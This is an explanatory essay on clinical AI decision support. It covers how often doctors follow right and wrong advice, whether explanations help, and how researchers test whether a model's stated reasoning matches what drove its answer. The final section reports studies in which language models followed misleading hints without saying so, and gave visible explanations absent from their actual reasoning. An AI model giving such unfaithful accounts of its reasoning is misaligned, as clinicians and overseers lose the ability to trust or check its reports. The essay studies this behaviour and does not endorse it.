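Software can do good overall even if doctors follow most of its wrong advice. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either in the standard way, by two radiologists, or with AI support. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. It was no more likely to raise a false alarm, and it cut the radiologists' workload by 44%. The radiologists presumably followed some wrong advice, as those in Dratsch's study did, but the trial's results also include the benefit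 of the correct advice.

The following formula puts both mistakes on one scale:

expected loss per patient = *a* × *r* × *C*ᵣ + (1 − *a*) × *f* × *C*_f,

where *a* is the software's accuracy, *r* is the share of right advice that doctors reject, and *f* is the share of wrong advice that they follow. *C*ᵣ and *C*_f are the average costs to the patient of those two mistakes. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, there is no other way for a doctor who sees the advice to end up wrong.

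This example assumes that doctors reject 20% of right advice and follow 60% of wrong advice, roughly as the examiners in the Barrett's study did, and that both mistakes are equally harmful. It also assumes that with persuasive explanations, doctors reject only 10% of right advice but follow 90% of wrong advice. These last figures are pessimistic, because acceptance of wrong advice rises three times as much as acceptance of right advice. The last three columns of the table give the number of wrong diagnoses per 100 patients.

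| Software's accuracy | Explanations | From rejecting right advice | From following wrong advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | None | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 75% | Persuasive | 7.5 | 22.5 | 30 |
| 95% | None | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| 95% | Persuasive | 9.5 | 4.5 | 14 |

When the software is 75% accurate, persuasive explanations prevent 7.5 wrong diagnoses and cause 7.5 others, so they have no net benefit. At 95% accuracy, they prevent 9.5 and cause 1.5. The same explanations do more good as the software improves because doctors receive more good advice that they might otherwise reject and less bad advice that they might be persuaded to follow.

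#### Unequal costs

If following wrong advice is more harmful than rejecting right advice, persuasion does net harm at 75% accuracy. At 95%, it still helps unless following wrong advice is more than about six times as harmful (9.5 divided by 1.5). If persuasion raised acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same number of percentage points, it would stop helping when the ratio of the two harms reached the odds that the advice is right, which are 3 to 1 at 75% accuracy and 19 to 1 at 95%.

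Either following wrong advice or rejecting right advice can be the more harmful mistake, depending on what the advice was. A doctor can miss a bleed in the brain by rejecting a correct warning or by accepting a false all-clear. Rejecting a correct all-clear or accepting a false alarm may lead only to another scan. A hospital therefore has to know what kinds of error its software makes. If nearly all the errors are false alarms, following wrong advice does little harm, and the case for accepting the software's advice is stronger than its accuracy figure suggests, but the case is weaker if most of the errors are missed bleeds.

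The formula also leaves out risks to the doctor. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who overrule AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who worries about this has a reason to accept advice she doubts. She would then reject less right advice but also follow more wrong advice. Persuasive explanations would add to this pressure to accept advice.

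### Better models and rarer errors

In the table, doctors who followed every piece of advice would have made 25 wrong diagnoses when the software was 75% accurate and 5 when it was 95% accurate. Doctors given advice without explanations made 30 and 22, so their own judgement caused 5 extra errors with the weaker software and 17 with the stronger.

In a randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and physicians with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), which summarises a recent article in *JAMA*, raises the possibility that physician supervision sometimes makes AI less accurate.

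Models have improved a great deal since that trial. Even OpenAI's o3, which newer models have long since replaced, put the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases, according to Medical Economics. Twenty internal-medicine physicians scored 15.9% on 302 of those cases. But complex cases are not typical of a doctor's work, and a model can do better than doctors on them without being right 95% of the time. A model with o3's record still gives a lot of wrong advice on difficult cases, and persuading doctors to accept all of its advice would be worthwhile only because they do so much worse alone.

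The calculation also assumes that doctors behave the same way however accurate the software is, which may not be true. At 75% accuracy, doctors who follow 60% of the software's wrong advice catch 10 errors per 100 patients. If 95% accuracy led them to follow 90% of its wrong advice, they would catch only 0.5 errors per 100 patients.

There is some evidence for such a change. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, 2026), a minority of surveyed radiologists who used software to detect brain bleeds reported examining a scan less closely after the software had found nothing. Doctors may also lose the skill to notice errors. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted AI, and in 22.4% after they had used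 it routinely. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else could have caused the fall.

At 95% accuracy, following 90% of wrong advice instead of 60% adds only 1.5 wrong diagnoses per 100 patients, so these missed errors don't by themselves defeat the argument for acceptance. The greater danger is that the software gets worse and nobody notices. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanners and the software's accuracy drops from 95% to 60%. Doctors who follow 60% of wrong advice would catch 16 of the software's 40 errors per 100 patients, while those who had come to follow 90% would catch only 4.

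It is hard to measure how readily doctors follow wrong advice from very accurate software. The software was wrong on 20% of the brain scans and 24% of the mammograms, and the researchers in Pakistan put errors into half of the recommendations that one group received. Participants therefore had more chances to become suspicious than doctors using better software would have. Researchers would need about 3,000 cases to observe even 30 wrong suggestions from software that is right 99% of the time.

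## Whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong

Clinicians often follow wrong advice even when it comes without an explanation. An explanation might help by giving them reasons to check against the patient, or it might make the wrong advice more convincing.

Three medical experiments compared people who saw explanations with people who didn't, and separated the results for right and wrong advice. In all three, written rationales made people more likely to choose the software's answer, largely regardless of whether it was right. The main exception was a group of primary care physicians. Their expertise may have helped them resist the software's errors, or their accuracy may already have been too low to fall much further.

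### The effect on right and wrong advice

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested 257 medical students at a teaching hospital in China. Each student read 15 short patient cases and divided 100 percentage points among five possible drugs, according to how likely each was to be correct. The student then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o and divided the points again. The students' pay depended on how close their points came to the right answer. The cases came from a bank of 817 exam questions, of which GPT-4o answered 73.4% correctly. The students scored 61.7% on similar questions without help.

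About half of the students also saw the model's reasons. In one case, a 68-year-old man who had once had a heart attack needed a drug for his blood fats. The explanation included his test results, a comparison with the recommended targets, and the argument that patients at such high risk should usually start with a statin.

The table shows the average number of points that students finally put on the correct drug, over 3,855 decisions.

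| AI's advice | Student's first answer | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | All cases | 87.4 | 93.7 |
| Right | Right | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| Right | Wrong | 74.6 | 88.4 |
| Wrong | All cases | 14.3 | 9.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9 | 3.6 |

Explanations raised students' scores by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered them by 4.9 points when it was wrong. They helped most when they led students to correct a mistake, and hurt most when they led students to abandon a right answer. Students also became more confident in their answers with explanations, even when the AI was wrong.

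Because the AI was right in 73% of cases, the explanations raised students' average overall by 3.3 points, from about 68 to about 71. But a student who had put all 100 points on the AI's choice every time would have averaged about 73. The explanations made students more accurate by bringing them closer to copying the AI.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found the same pattern among 623 people without medical training. After a short tutorial, participants looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma or an ordinary mole. They saw advice from a neural network that was right about 10 of the 12. Some saw only its prediction and confidence score. Others also saw a saliency map, three similar images, or a rationale written by GPT-4V. The next table shows how the advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

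| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Also a saliency map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Also similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Also a rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the article, reports the same effects for rationales, about 13% and 21%.

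Of the explanation types, rationales helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The extra harm compared with showing only the prediction was statistically significant, but rationales' overall advantage of 2.9 points could be due to chance. A rationale's quality seemed to matter little. When the AI was right, rationales outperformed saliency maps by about 12 points even among explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

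The misleading rationales rarely contained made-up details. In one case the network labelled an unusual but benign mole as melanoma, and the rationale was that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but an unusual benign mole can also be somewhat asymmetric. A lay reader who looked back at the photograph would probably have seen the asymmetry.

### How one effect causes both the gain and the harm

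Khanna and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. It starts from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of new evidence, and adds a factor for how convincing the explanation is:

posterior odds = prior odds × μ / [(1 − μ)/(n − 1)] × exp(λq).

The two odds are the odds that the recommended drug is the right one, before and after the advice. μ is the AI's accuracy, and *n* is the number of options. The middle term compares the chance that the AI recommends this drug when the drug is right with the chance that it does so when the drug is wrong, assuming that the AI's mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options. In the last term, *q* is how good the reader thinks the explanation is, from 0 to 1, and λ is how strongly explanations sway that reader.

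Suppose a student gives a drug a 30% chance of being right, and an AI with 73% accuracy recommends it. The prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. With five options, the AI's recommendation multiplies these odds by 0.73/0.0675, or 10.8, which raises them to about 4.6. A student who followed Bayes' rule and ignored the quality of the explanation would therefore give the drug an 82% chance of being right. If the explanation multiplies the odds by a further 1.5, they rise to about 7, or a probability of 87%.

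If the AI is wrong and the student had given the correct drug a 50% chance, the recommended drug still rises from 30% to 82%, or to 87% with the explanation. The other four drugs share the remainder in their original proportions, so the correct one drops to 12.7% without the explanation and 9.0% with it. The same factor of 1.5 therefore raises the student's accuracy when the AI is right and lowers it when the AI is wrong. The decrease from 12.7% to 9.0% is also close in size to the one Khanna and colleagues observed, from 14.3 points to 9.4.

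#### How accurate the students took the AI to be

The researchers also ran the formula backwards to calculate how accurate a student must have thought the AI was. If *p* is the student's prior for the recommended drug and π is the posterior, then

implied accuracy = πs / [p(1 − π) + πs], where s = (1 − p)/(n − 1).

A student who moves from 30% to 85% has treated the AI as about 77% accurate. (The paper uses this case as an illustration and puts the answer at about 85%, which its own formula does not support. The student trusts the AI by 4 points too much, not 12.)

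Students who saw explanations treated the AI as 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. The first figure is 15.2 points above the AI's real accuracy of 73%, a gap emphasized in the paper's abstract. But students who saw no explanations treated the AI as 83.9% accurate when it was right, so explanations account for only 4.3 of the 15.2 points. Students were told only that the AI's accuracy was above 70%, so a guess of 80% was consistent with their instructions.

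Explanations hardly changed how well students told right advice from wrong, as measured by the difference in credit they gave the two. In these figures, students gave right advice 8.1 points more credit than wrong advice without explanations and 9.0 points more with them. Khanna and colleagues, however, conclude that explanations made students worse at telling the two apart.

The researchers based their conclusion on a different measure, the distance between a student's first and second set of points. Explanations increased that distance more for wrong advice than for right advice. But students who already favoured the correct drug had little to change when the AI agreed with them, so this difference could appear even if their discernment stayed the same. The safer conclusion is that explanations increased trust in all the advice and did little to help students tell right advice from wrong.

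### How accurate the software has to be

If explanations help on right advice and harm on wrong advice, then whether they help on average depends on how often the software is right. Let *b* be the gain when it is right and *h* the loss when it is wrong. The two balance when

break-even accuracy = h / (b + h).

For Khanna's students, the break-even accuracy is 4.9/11.2, or about 44%. For Xu's lay users, the fair comparison is between the rationale and the prediction alone. The rationale added 4.8 points when the advice was right (13.4 minus 8.6) and took away 6.5 when it was wrong (21.1 minus 14.6), so the break-even accuracy is about 58%. Both AIs were well above these levels, at 73% and 83%.

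Explanations can therefore help on average and still do serious harm when the advice is wrong, so people can quote one half of the same experiment for explanations and the other half against them. If the effects on Khanna's students stayed the same with software that was right 90% of the time, explanations would raise accuracy by 5.2 points on average but still lower it in the 10% of cases where the software was wrong.

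The gain and the loss probably vary, although the calculation holds them fixed. Better software tends to fail on harder cases, where users have fewer right answers to give up. The estimates are also uncertain. The confidence interval for the harm to Khanna's students runs from 1.8 to 8.0 points, and that range alone would put the break-even anywhere from about 23% to 56%.

It also treats all mistakes as equally serious. Explanations would have done net harm in Khanna's experiment if a point lost on wrong advice mattered about three and a half times as much as a point gained on right advice. The ratio for Xu's lay users is similar. In skin cancer diagnosis, the harm from different mistakes can differ by much more than that, because missing a melanoma can be fatal. Most of the lay users' improvement came from ordinary moles that they would otherwise have called melanoma. With AI advice, their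 accuracy rose by 11 points on ordinary moles and by a statistically insignificant half a point on melanomas.

### Showing probabilities

One possible remedy is to show how sure the software is. Khanna and colleagues gave half of their students a single recommendation and the other half the AI's top two choices with a probability for each, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. They expected the probabilities to make students more cautious about wrong advice. The table again gives the average points on the correct drug.

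| Format | Explanation | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | No | 89.0 | 10.4 |
| One recommendation | Yes | 95.6 | 7.3 |
| Two choices with probabilities | No | 85.7 | 18.2 |
| Two choices with probabilities | Yes | 91.7 | 11.6 |

When the AI's advice was wrong, explanations lowered students' performance by 6.6 points if they saw probabilities and by 3.1 points if they did not. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a convincing explanation makes students too certain of advice that the AI presented as uncertain. The break-even accuracy rises from 32% with one recommendation to 52% with probabilities.

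However, the difference between the two losses is small enough to be due to chance. The students who saw probabilities also did better on wrong advice than those who did not, with or without explanations. Explanations could lower their accuracy more because the probabilities had raised it. Part of that benefit may have come from seeing a second choice, which could be the correct drug.

GPT-4o's stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether its answers were correct. It was right 74.4% of the time in the roughly half of cases where it was most confident, and 73.4% of the time over the whole question bank, so students could not have used its probabilities to pick out many of its mistakes. A well-calibrated model might give a different result.

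### Whether wrong advice comes with worse explanations

Khanna's model assumes that explanations are equally good, on average, for right and wrong advice. The researchers argue that a language model writes its explanation from the recommendation and the case, with no information about whether the recommendation is right, so the text reads equally well either way. If so, the explanation could not help any reader judge whether to accept the advice. They did not measure whether this assumption holds.

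The chest X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues gives a reason to think explanations can help readers spot wrong advice. Three radiologists rated the medical correctness of the explanations, and those attached to wrong advice generally scored much lower. If a network wrongly detects collapsed lung tissue, a sentence describing where the collapse is has to be false, and a careful reader with the X-ray could notice.

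Kayser and colleagues then tested whether readers did notice. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, and the software suggested one finding for each, with 70% of its suggestions correct. Equal numbers of suggestions came with no explanation, a saliency map, a rationale, or both a map and a rationale. Participants thought they were using four different AI models, but the same network made all the suggestions.

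About 78% of participants ranked the software that gave only rationales first or second out of the four, so a company that trained its explanations on such rankings would reward text explanations. The software with saliency maps had the worst average rank, and participants judged it to be 17% less accurate than the software with rationales.

Their decisions did not match these preferences. Across all X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions, though a rationale added about 7 seconds to a 36-second decision. When the advice was wrong, participants who saw rationales alone were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw saliency maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. When wrong advice came with a relatively correct explanation, participants who saw a rationale were about 10 points more likely to agree with the advice than if they had seen no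 explanation.

#### When the explanation fits the advice

The researchers divided the explanations into a more correct half and a less correct half. A more correct explanation of right advice helps the reader accept it, and a less correct explanation of wrong advice can expose the mistake. In these two cases, participants who saw both a rationale and a saliency map were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw no explanation, and 7.1 points more accurate than those who saw only a rationale. In the other two cases, where a more correct explanation supports wrong advice or a less correct one undermines right advice, explanations tended to lower accuracy, by 4.9 points for saliency maps.

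Participants responded to whether explanations were correct, but more so for saliency maps than for rationales. A map that highlights an empty part of the lung immediately looks odd. Participants who correctly rejected wrong advice said saliency maps had been more useful the worse the maps were. Bad rationales did not have this effect.

Kayser and colleagues recommend combining text with saliency maps. The combination's advantage remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, unlike some of their other results. But the advantage applies only when the explanation fits the advice, and a hospital cannot restrict explanations to those cases without already knowing which advice is right. The researchers also chose the X-rays so that explanations of every level of correctness would appear about equally often, whereas a real product would have a different mix.

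#### What this means for the model

In Khanna's model, exp(λq) can never be less than 1, so even a very bad explanation cannot lower a reader's confidence in the advice. Real readers can do better by treating a bad explanation as evidence against the advice. Suppose that 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice comes with an explanation that makes sense to the doctor. When she sees one, she should multiply the odds that the advice is right by 90/60, or 1.5. In the earlier example, her confidence would rise from 82% to 87%, as the supposedly biased student's did. When she sees an explanation that makes no sense, she should multiply the odds by 10/40, or 0.25, and her confidence should fall from 82% to 54%.

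Giving weight to a good explanation is therefore reasonable if bad explanations are more common with wrong advice, and if the doctor trusts advice less when its explanation is bad. The people in these experiments seem to have given weight to good explanations more readily than they discounted advice with bad ones.

How much a reader can learn this way depends on the model that writes the explanations. Kayser's rationales came from a small model trained on sentences from radiologists' reports. A more capable language model might make fewer statements that a doctor can see are false, which would bring Khanna's assumption closer to the truth. The quality of an explanation can also be hard to judge. The three dermatologists who rated Xu's explanations had only fair to moderate agreement on which ones were correct and informative.

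None of the three experiments varied faithfulness. In Xu's, GPT-4V wrote its rationales from only the photograph and the other network's diagnosis, so they were not reports of how that network worked. In Khanna's, GPT-4o wrote both the recommendation and the reasons, and nobody tested whether the reasons had influenced the recommendation. Kayser's saliency maps did come from calculations inside the network, but they were also vaguer and less popular than the written explanations, and either difference could explain why people relied on them less. These experiments therefore found harm from plausible explanations, and faithful ones might do more or less harm.

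### Expertise

Xu and colleagues gave a harder task to 153 primary care physicians, who typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. The software was right on about 79% of the photographs. Wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Zewe quotes Xu as saying that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion.

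This may be right, but the physicians also had very little accuracy to lose, because their first diagnosis without help was correct for only 11.5% of the photographs. The experiment could show a fall in accuracy only among the roughly 75 physicians who answered before seeing the advice, and each of them saw two or three photographs on which the AI was wrong. At 11.5%, they would have diagnosed about 22 of those photographs correctly without help, or five or six for each kind of explanation, so the experiment could hardly have detected any harm.

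In Khanna's study, adding an explanation to wrong advice lowered students' points on the correct drug by 2.6 in the least competent quarter and by 10.0 in the most competent. The weakest students lost less because they had only 9.2 points on the correct drug to begin with, compared with 25.5 for the strongest, not because they were better at resisting errors. For the strongest quarter, the benefit of explanations would offset the harm only if the AI was about 70% accurate, which is close to the accuracy it achieved.

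The physicians also resisted much of the correct advice. The AI was right for far more than a third of the photographs, but with its help the physicians put the correct diagnosis first for only about a third. They included it among their three diagnoses for about 60%. Some of their apparent ability to spot errors may be a general reluctance to change their first choice.

#### Comparing students with physicians

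Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty. More of the students than the physicians were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was right. Participants who reported less expertise in skin disease were also more likely to be deferential.

But someone can meet this definition without deferring to the AI. A physician who ignored the AI completely, and had an 11.5% chance of being right about any photograph, would have a 78% chance of being wrong about both of two photographs that the AI got wrong, so she would probably count as deferential. Students who knew less would meet the definition more often than physicians even if they followed the AI no more than physicians did. The same problem affects another of the study's findings, that the most deferential participants had been the least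 accurate without help.

The comparison still somewhat supports the idea that expertise protects people, since the students relied more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. A much better test would give physicians cases they could usually diagnose on their own, with wrong advice on some of them.

#### Whether experts need explanations

Physicians improved most with the prediction alone, which raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 25.8 points. Rationales helped least, with a gain of 17.7 points, though the 8-point difference could be due to chance. With rationales, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI, even when the AI was wrong. Lay people's confidence matched their accuracy less well with rationales when the AI was wrong.

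Specialists can also gain from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when it also gave explanations. The score averages the share of melanomas and the share of other moles that they identified correctly. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The average gain could come from better judgement or from accepting more advice from an accurate AI. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that such explanations raised dermatologists' trust in the AI and their confidence in their own diagnoses, which is consistent with either cause.

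### Explaining only some of the advice

Khanna and colleagues propose that software should withhold explanations when they are likely to mislead. They estimate that showing explanations only to less competent doctors would raise accuracy by 4.7 points, and showing them only when the AI is especially confident would raise it by 4.4 points, compared with 3.3 points for always showing them.

The larger figures average only the cases in which someone would see an explanation, about half of the total under either rule. Averaged over all cases, each rule gains about 2.3 points. By the paper's estimates, both rules therefore do worse than always explaining, because explanations also helped on average in the other half of the cases.

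When the researchers divided students by competence and confidence, explanations did net harm only to those who were competent but unsure of themselves. With explanations, these students scored 3.6 points higher when the advice was right and 12.4 points lower when it was wrong, a net loss of 0.7 points. Students who were often wrong but confident gained the most, at 9.9 points. These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers did not find a statistically significant three-way interaction between explanations, competence and confidence, so a hospital would need firmer evidence before withholding explanations from its more competent doctors.

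The paper's financial estimates are also wrong. The stated value of universal explanations is $1.82 billion a year, based on 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses and a cost of $11,000 per error. Multiplying those two numbers together and taking 3.3% of the result gives about $182 billion, a hundred times as much.

### Answering before seeing the advice

A different remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the software's. Xu and colleagues had about half of their participants do this. The others saw the advice along with the photograph, answered, and then reconsidered after the advice disappeared.

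The order had no detectable effect on the accuracy of people's final answers. But when the advice came first, the share of lay people who were right only when the AI was right was about 8 percentage points higher. This difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for other factors. Among physicians who saw rationales, the share was 19 points higher when the advice came first. The study split its 153 physicians across eight combinations of explanation and order, with about 19 in each, so the difference amounts to three or four people. It also depends on the same flawed measure of deference.

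In Columbia DBMI's account, Xu nonetheless says that physicians deferred particularly strongly when rationales came first. The researchers recommend that clinicians record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Zewe reports a further suggestion that the AI then point out other conditions to consider instead of defending its own answer at greater length. The experiment did not test that design.

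Asking people to answer before they see the advice takes little effort and may help, but explanations can still mislead them. Khanna's students all answered first, and explanations still drew those who had been right towards the AI's mistakes. Xu's lay users had also given their own answers before the 21-point fall.

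## Whether a medical model's stated reasoning matches what drives its answer

In Khanna's experiment, GPT-4o both chose the drugs and wrote the reasons for them, so its reasons could have accurately described how it chose. Reading the reasons can't show whether they did, so researchers change the question or the reasoning, run the model again, and check whether the explanation mentioned whatever affected the answer.

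### Three tests from outside

Companies rarely let outsiders inspect the internal calculations of their language models, so most of these tests use only the text that goes in and the text that comes out. A hint test works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as "the correct answer is C".
3. Pick out the cases in which the answer moves from A to C. Little else has changed, so the cue probably caused the switch.
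4. Look for any mention of the cue in the explanation.

Researchers can test an explanation's faithfulness by adding a hint to the question that points to one answer, such as C. If the model switches to C, a faithful explanation has to mention the hint. An explanation that cites only the patient's symptoms has left out something that decided the answer. Passing the test proves less than failing it, because an explanation can mention the hint and still misreport everything else.

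In a removal test, researchers take a fact that the explanation cites, delete it from the question, and ask the model again. If the answer stays the same, the fact may not have mattered. In a counterfactual edit, they replace a fact, for example by changing "acute" to "chronic", and check whether the answer and the explanation change with it. They can also cut the chain of thought short or insert a mistake into it, then have the model continue from there.

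### Results on general questions

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this research to two 2023 studies. Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these shifted models' answers without being mentioned in their chains of thought. Lanham and colleagues truncated, corrupted and paraphrased the reasoning of Claude models, and found that how much the final answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly between tasks.

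Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six kinds of hint to reasoning models, which companies train to write a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young tested similar hints on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions from general and scientific exams. Some hints cited a Stanford professor, some claimed that the model had given the same answer before, and some offered an answer key obtained without authorisation. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Another language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another. A model's size hardly predicted how often it acknowledged the hint. Models acknowledged the supposed earlier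 answer least often (35.5%) and the unauthorised answer key most often (79.4%).

These percentages depend heavily on how the cases are scored. Young scored the same 10,276 cases a second way, by searching for telltale phrases and sending only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The overall rate rose to 82.6%, and Qwen3.5-27B moved from seventh place (68.3%) to first (98.9%). For the professor hint, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%.

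The methods disagree because they count different things. The phrase search counts any mention of the professor, while the judge assessed whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. If a chain of thought includes the professor's view, a plan to check it and then reasons for the professor's answer, the phrase search would count it but the judge could reject it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Young's judge, almost double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may each have contributed. Faithfulness percentages are therefore useful for comparing models within one study, but they may not be comparable across studies.

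#### Reasoning that the reader doesn't see

Reasoning models produce a long chain of thought and a shorter visible answer. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint, and searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint. In 55.4% of cases, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the visible answer. They appeared in both in 32.4% of cases, in neither in 11.8%, and in the answer alone in 0.5%.

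On one question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included the point that high blood sugar helps bacteria grow, which supported the option about urinary infections. The model then chose the hinted option, that mineral deposits are less likely to encrust a diabetic patient's catheter. The explanation in its visible answer was that people with diabetes pass more urine, which dilutes the minerals. According to Young, that argument appeared nowhere in the reasoning, but a nurse who read only the answer would not have known this.

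The 55.4% figure overstates how often this happens. Many of the visible answers were a single letter, with no stated reasons that could be inaccurate. The search terms also included everyday words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in thousands of words of reasoning without referring to a hint.

Clinicians usually cannot see a model's full chain of thought. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, point out that the companies behind the leading models withhold it, so a hospital that builds on those models cannot show it to anyone.

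### Hints in medical questions

Afolabi and colleagues tested three commercial models from 2025 that newer ones have since replaced. They used 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In the hint experiment they added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning. A program then searched the reasoning for phrases that referred to the hint.

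| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with no hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Correct with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Chose the wrong option in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Reasoning mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

Claude chose the hinted option about 80% of the time, whether or not its reasoning mentioned the hint.

With correct hints, all three models got 99% or 100% of the questions right, and the program found no acknowledgements of the hints. But the models got most of the questions right without hints, and a correct hint changed only 9% to 14% of their answers, so there was usually no influence to acknowledge. Young describes a larger gap in another group's test of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, where the model's reasoning acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

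Afolabi and colleagues accept that the phrase search could have missed subtle acknowledgements. A bigger limitation is that the hint was part of the user's message. A model trained to follow instructions may treat "the correct answer is B" as an instruction, and a user who typed those words doesn't need the reply to mention them. An unacknowledged cue does more harm when the reader has never seen it. Linzmayer and Elhadad give the example of a mistaken diagnosis that staff copy from one progress note to the next until it reads as confirmed history.

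#### A cue that had no effect

In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues put three worked examples before each question, all with the correct answer in position B. When the correct answer to the question itself was in another position, the models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. Their explanations should have mentioned the pattern if it had biased them towards B, but it had so little effect that leaving it out did not make the explanations unfaithful. Turpin and colleagues had found that similar patterns biased older models' answers. Newer models may be less susceptible, or these exam questions may have been too easy for the pattern to matter.

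*MedOmni-45°*, a medical benchmark from another group, covers seven kinds of hint. It scores models on accuracy, whether their reasoning acknowledges a misleading hint, and whether they resist it. According to Afolabi and colleagues' summary, the results showed a trade-off between safety and performance, and no model did well on both.

#### Assertions and fabricated evidence

Linzmayer and Elhadad compared two kinds of misleading cue on 8,627 medical questions. One simply asserted that a wrong option was correct, and the other supported that option with a fabricated clinical claim. They tested two open-weight models, the small R1-14B and the large OSS-120B, and GPT-5.4, a commercial model from March 2026. For 1,153 of the questions, they also checked whether the visible response mentioned the cue. The last two rows of the table show the share of responses that did not mention the cue multiplied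 by the share of those responses that followed it.

| | R1-14B | OSS-120B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Chose it after fabricated evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Response did not mention the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |
| Response did not mention the evidence | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Followed the assertion without mentioning it | 64% | 67% | 53% |
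| Followed the evidence without mentioning it | 1% | 8% | 1% |

Most responses that didn't mention the fabricated evidence had also rejected it, whereas most that didn't mention the assertion had adopted it. This makes sense because a false finding can serve as a reason and so gets repeated, but "the answer is C" has no medical content to repeat, so the model has to give other reasons.

A doctor might catch the repeated finding by checking the chart. But Linzmayer and Elhadad counted the evidence as disclosed whenever the response stated or paraphrased it, even if it presented the evidence as plain fact. A response could meet this standard without telling the reader where the claim came from.

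The chains of thought of the two open-weight models mentioned the cue far more often, in 81% to 98% of cases. An assertion attributed to an authority raised GPT-5.4's share of wrong choices by 71 percentage points, while one attributed to the patient raised it by only 4.

### A colleague's opinion

Real clinical notes often contain other doctors' opinions, though seldom a line that begins with "Hint". In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer 308 clinical questions and then had a supposed clinician disagree. For each of the 216 questions it had answered correctly, the clinician argued for each of the four wrong options in separate runs, 864 attempts in all.

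GPT-4o switched to a wrong answer in 1.2% of attempts when the clinician only named a wrong answer, in 31.2% when the clinician added a plausible but fabricated argument, and in 38.7% when the clinician also had professional authority. GPT-4o had written the arguments itself, after the researchers told it that the wrong option was correct.

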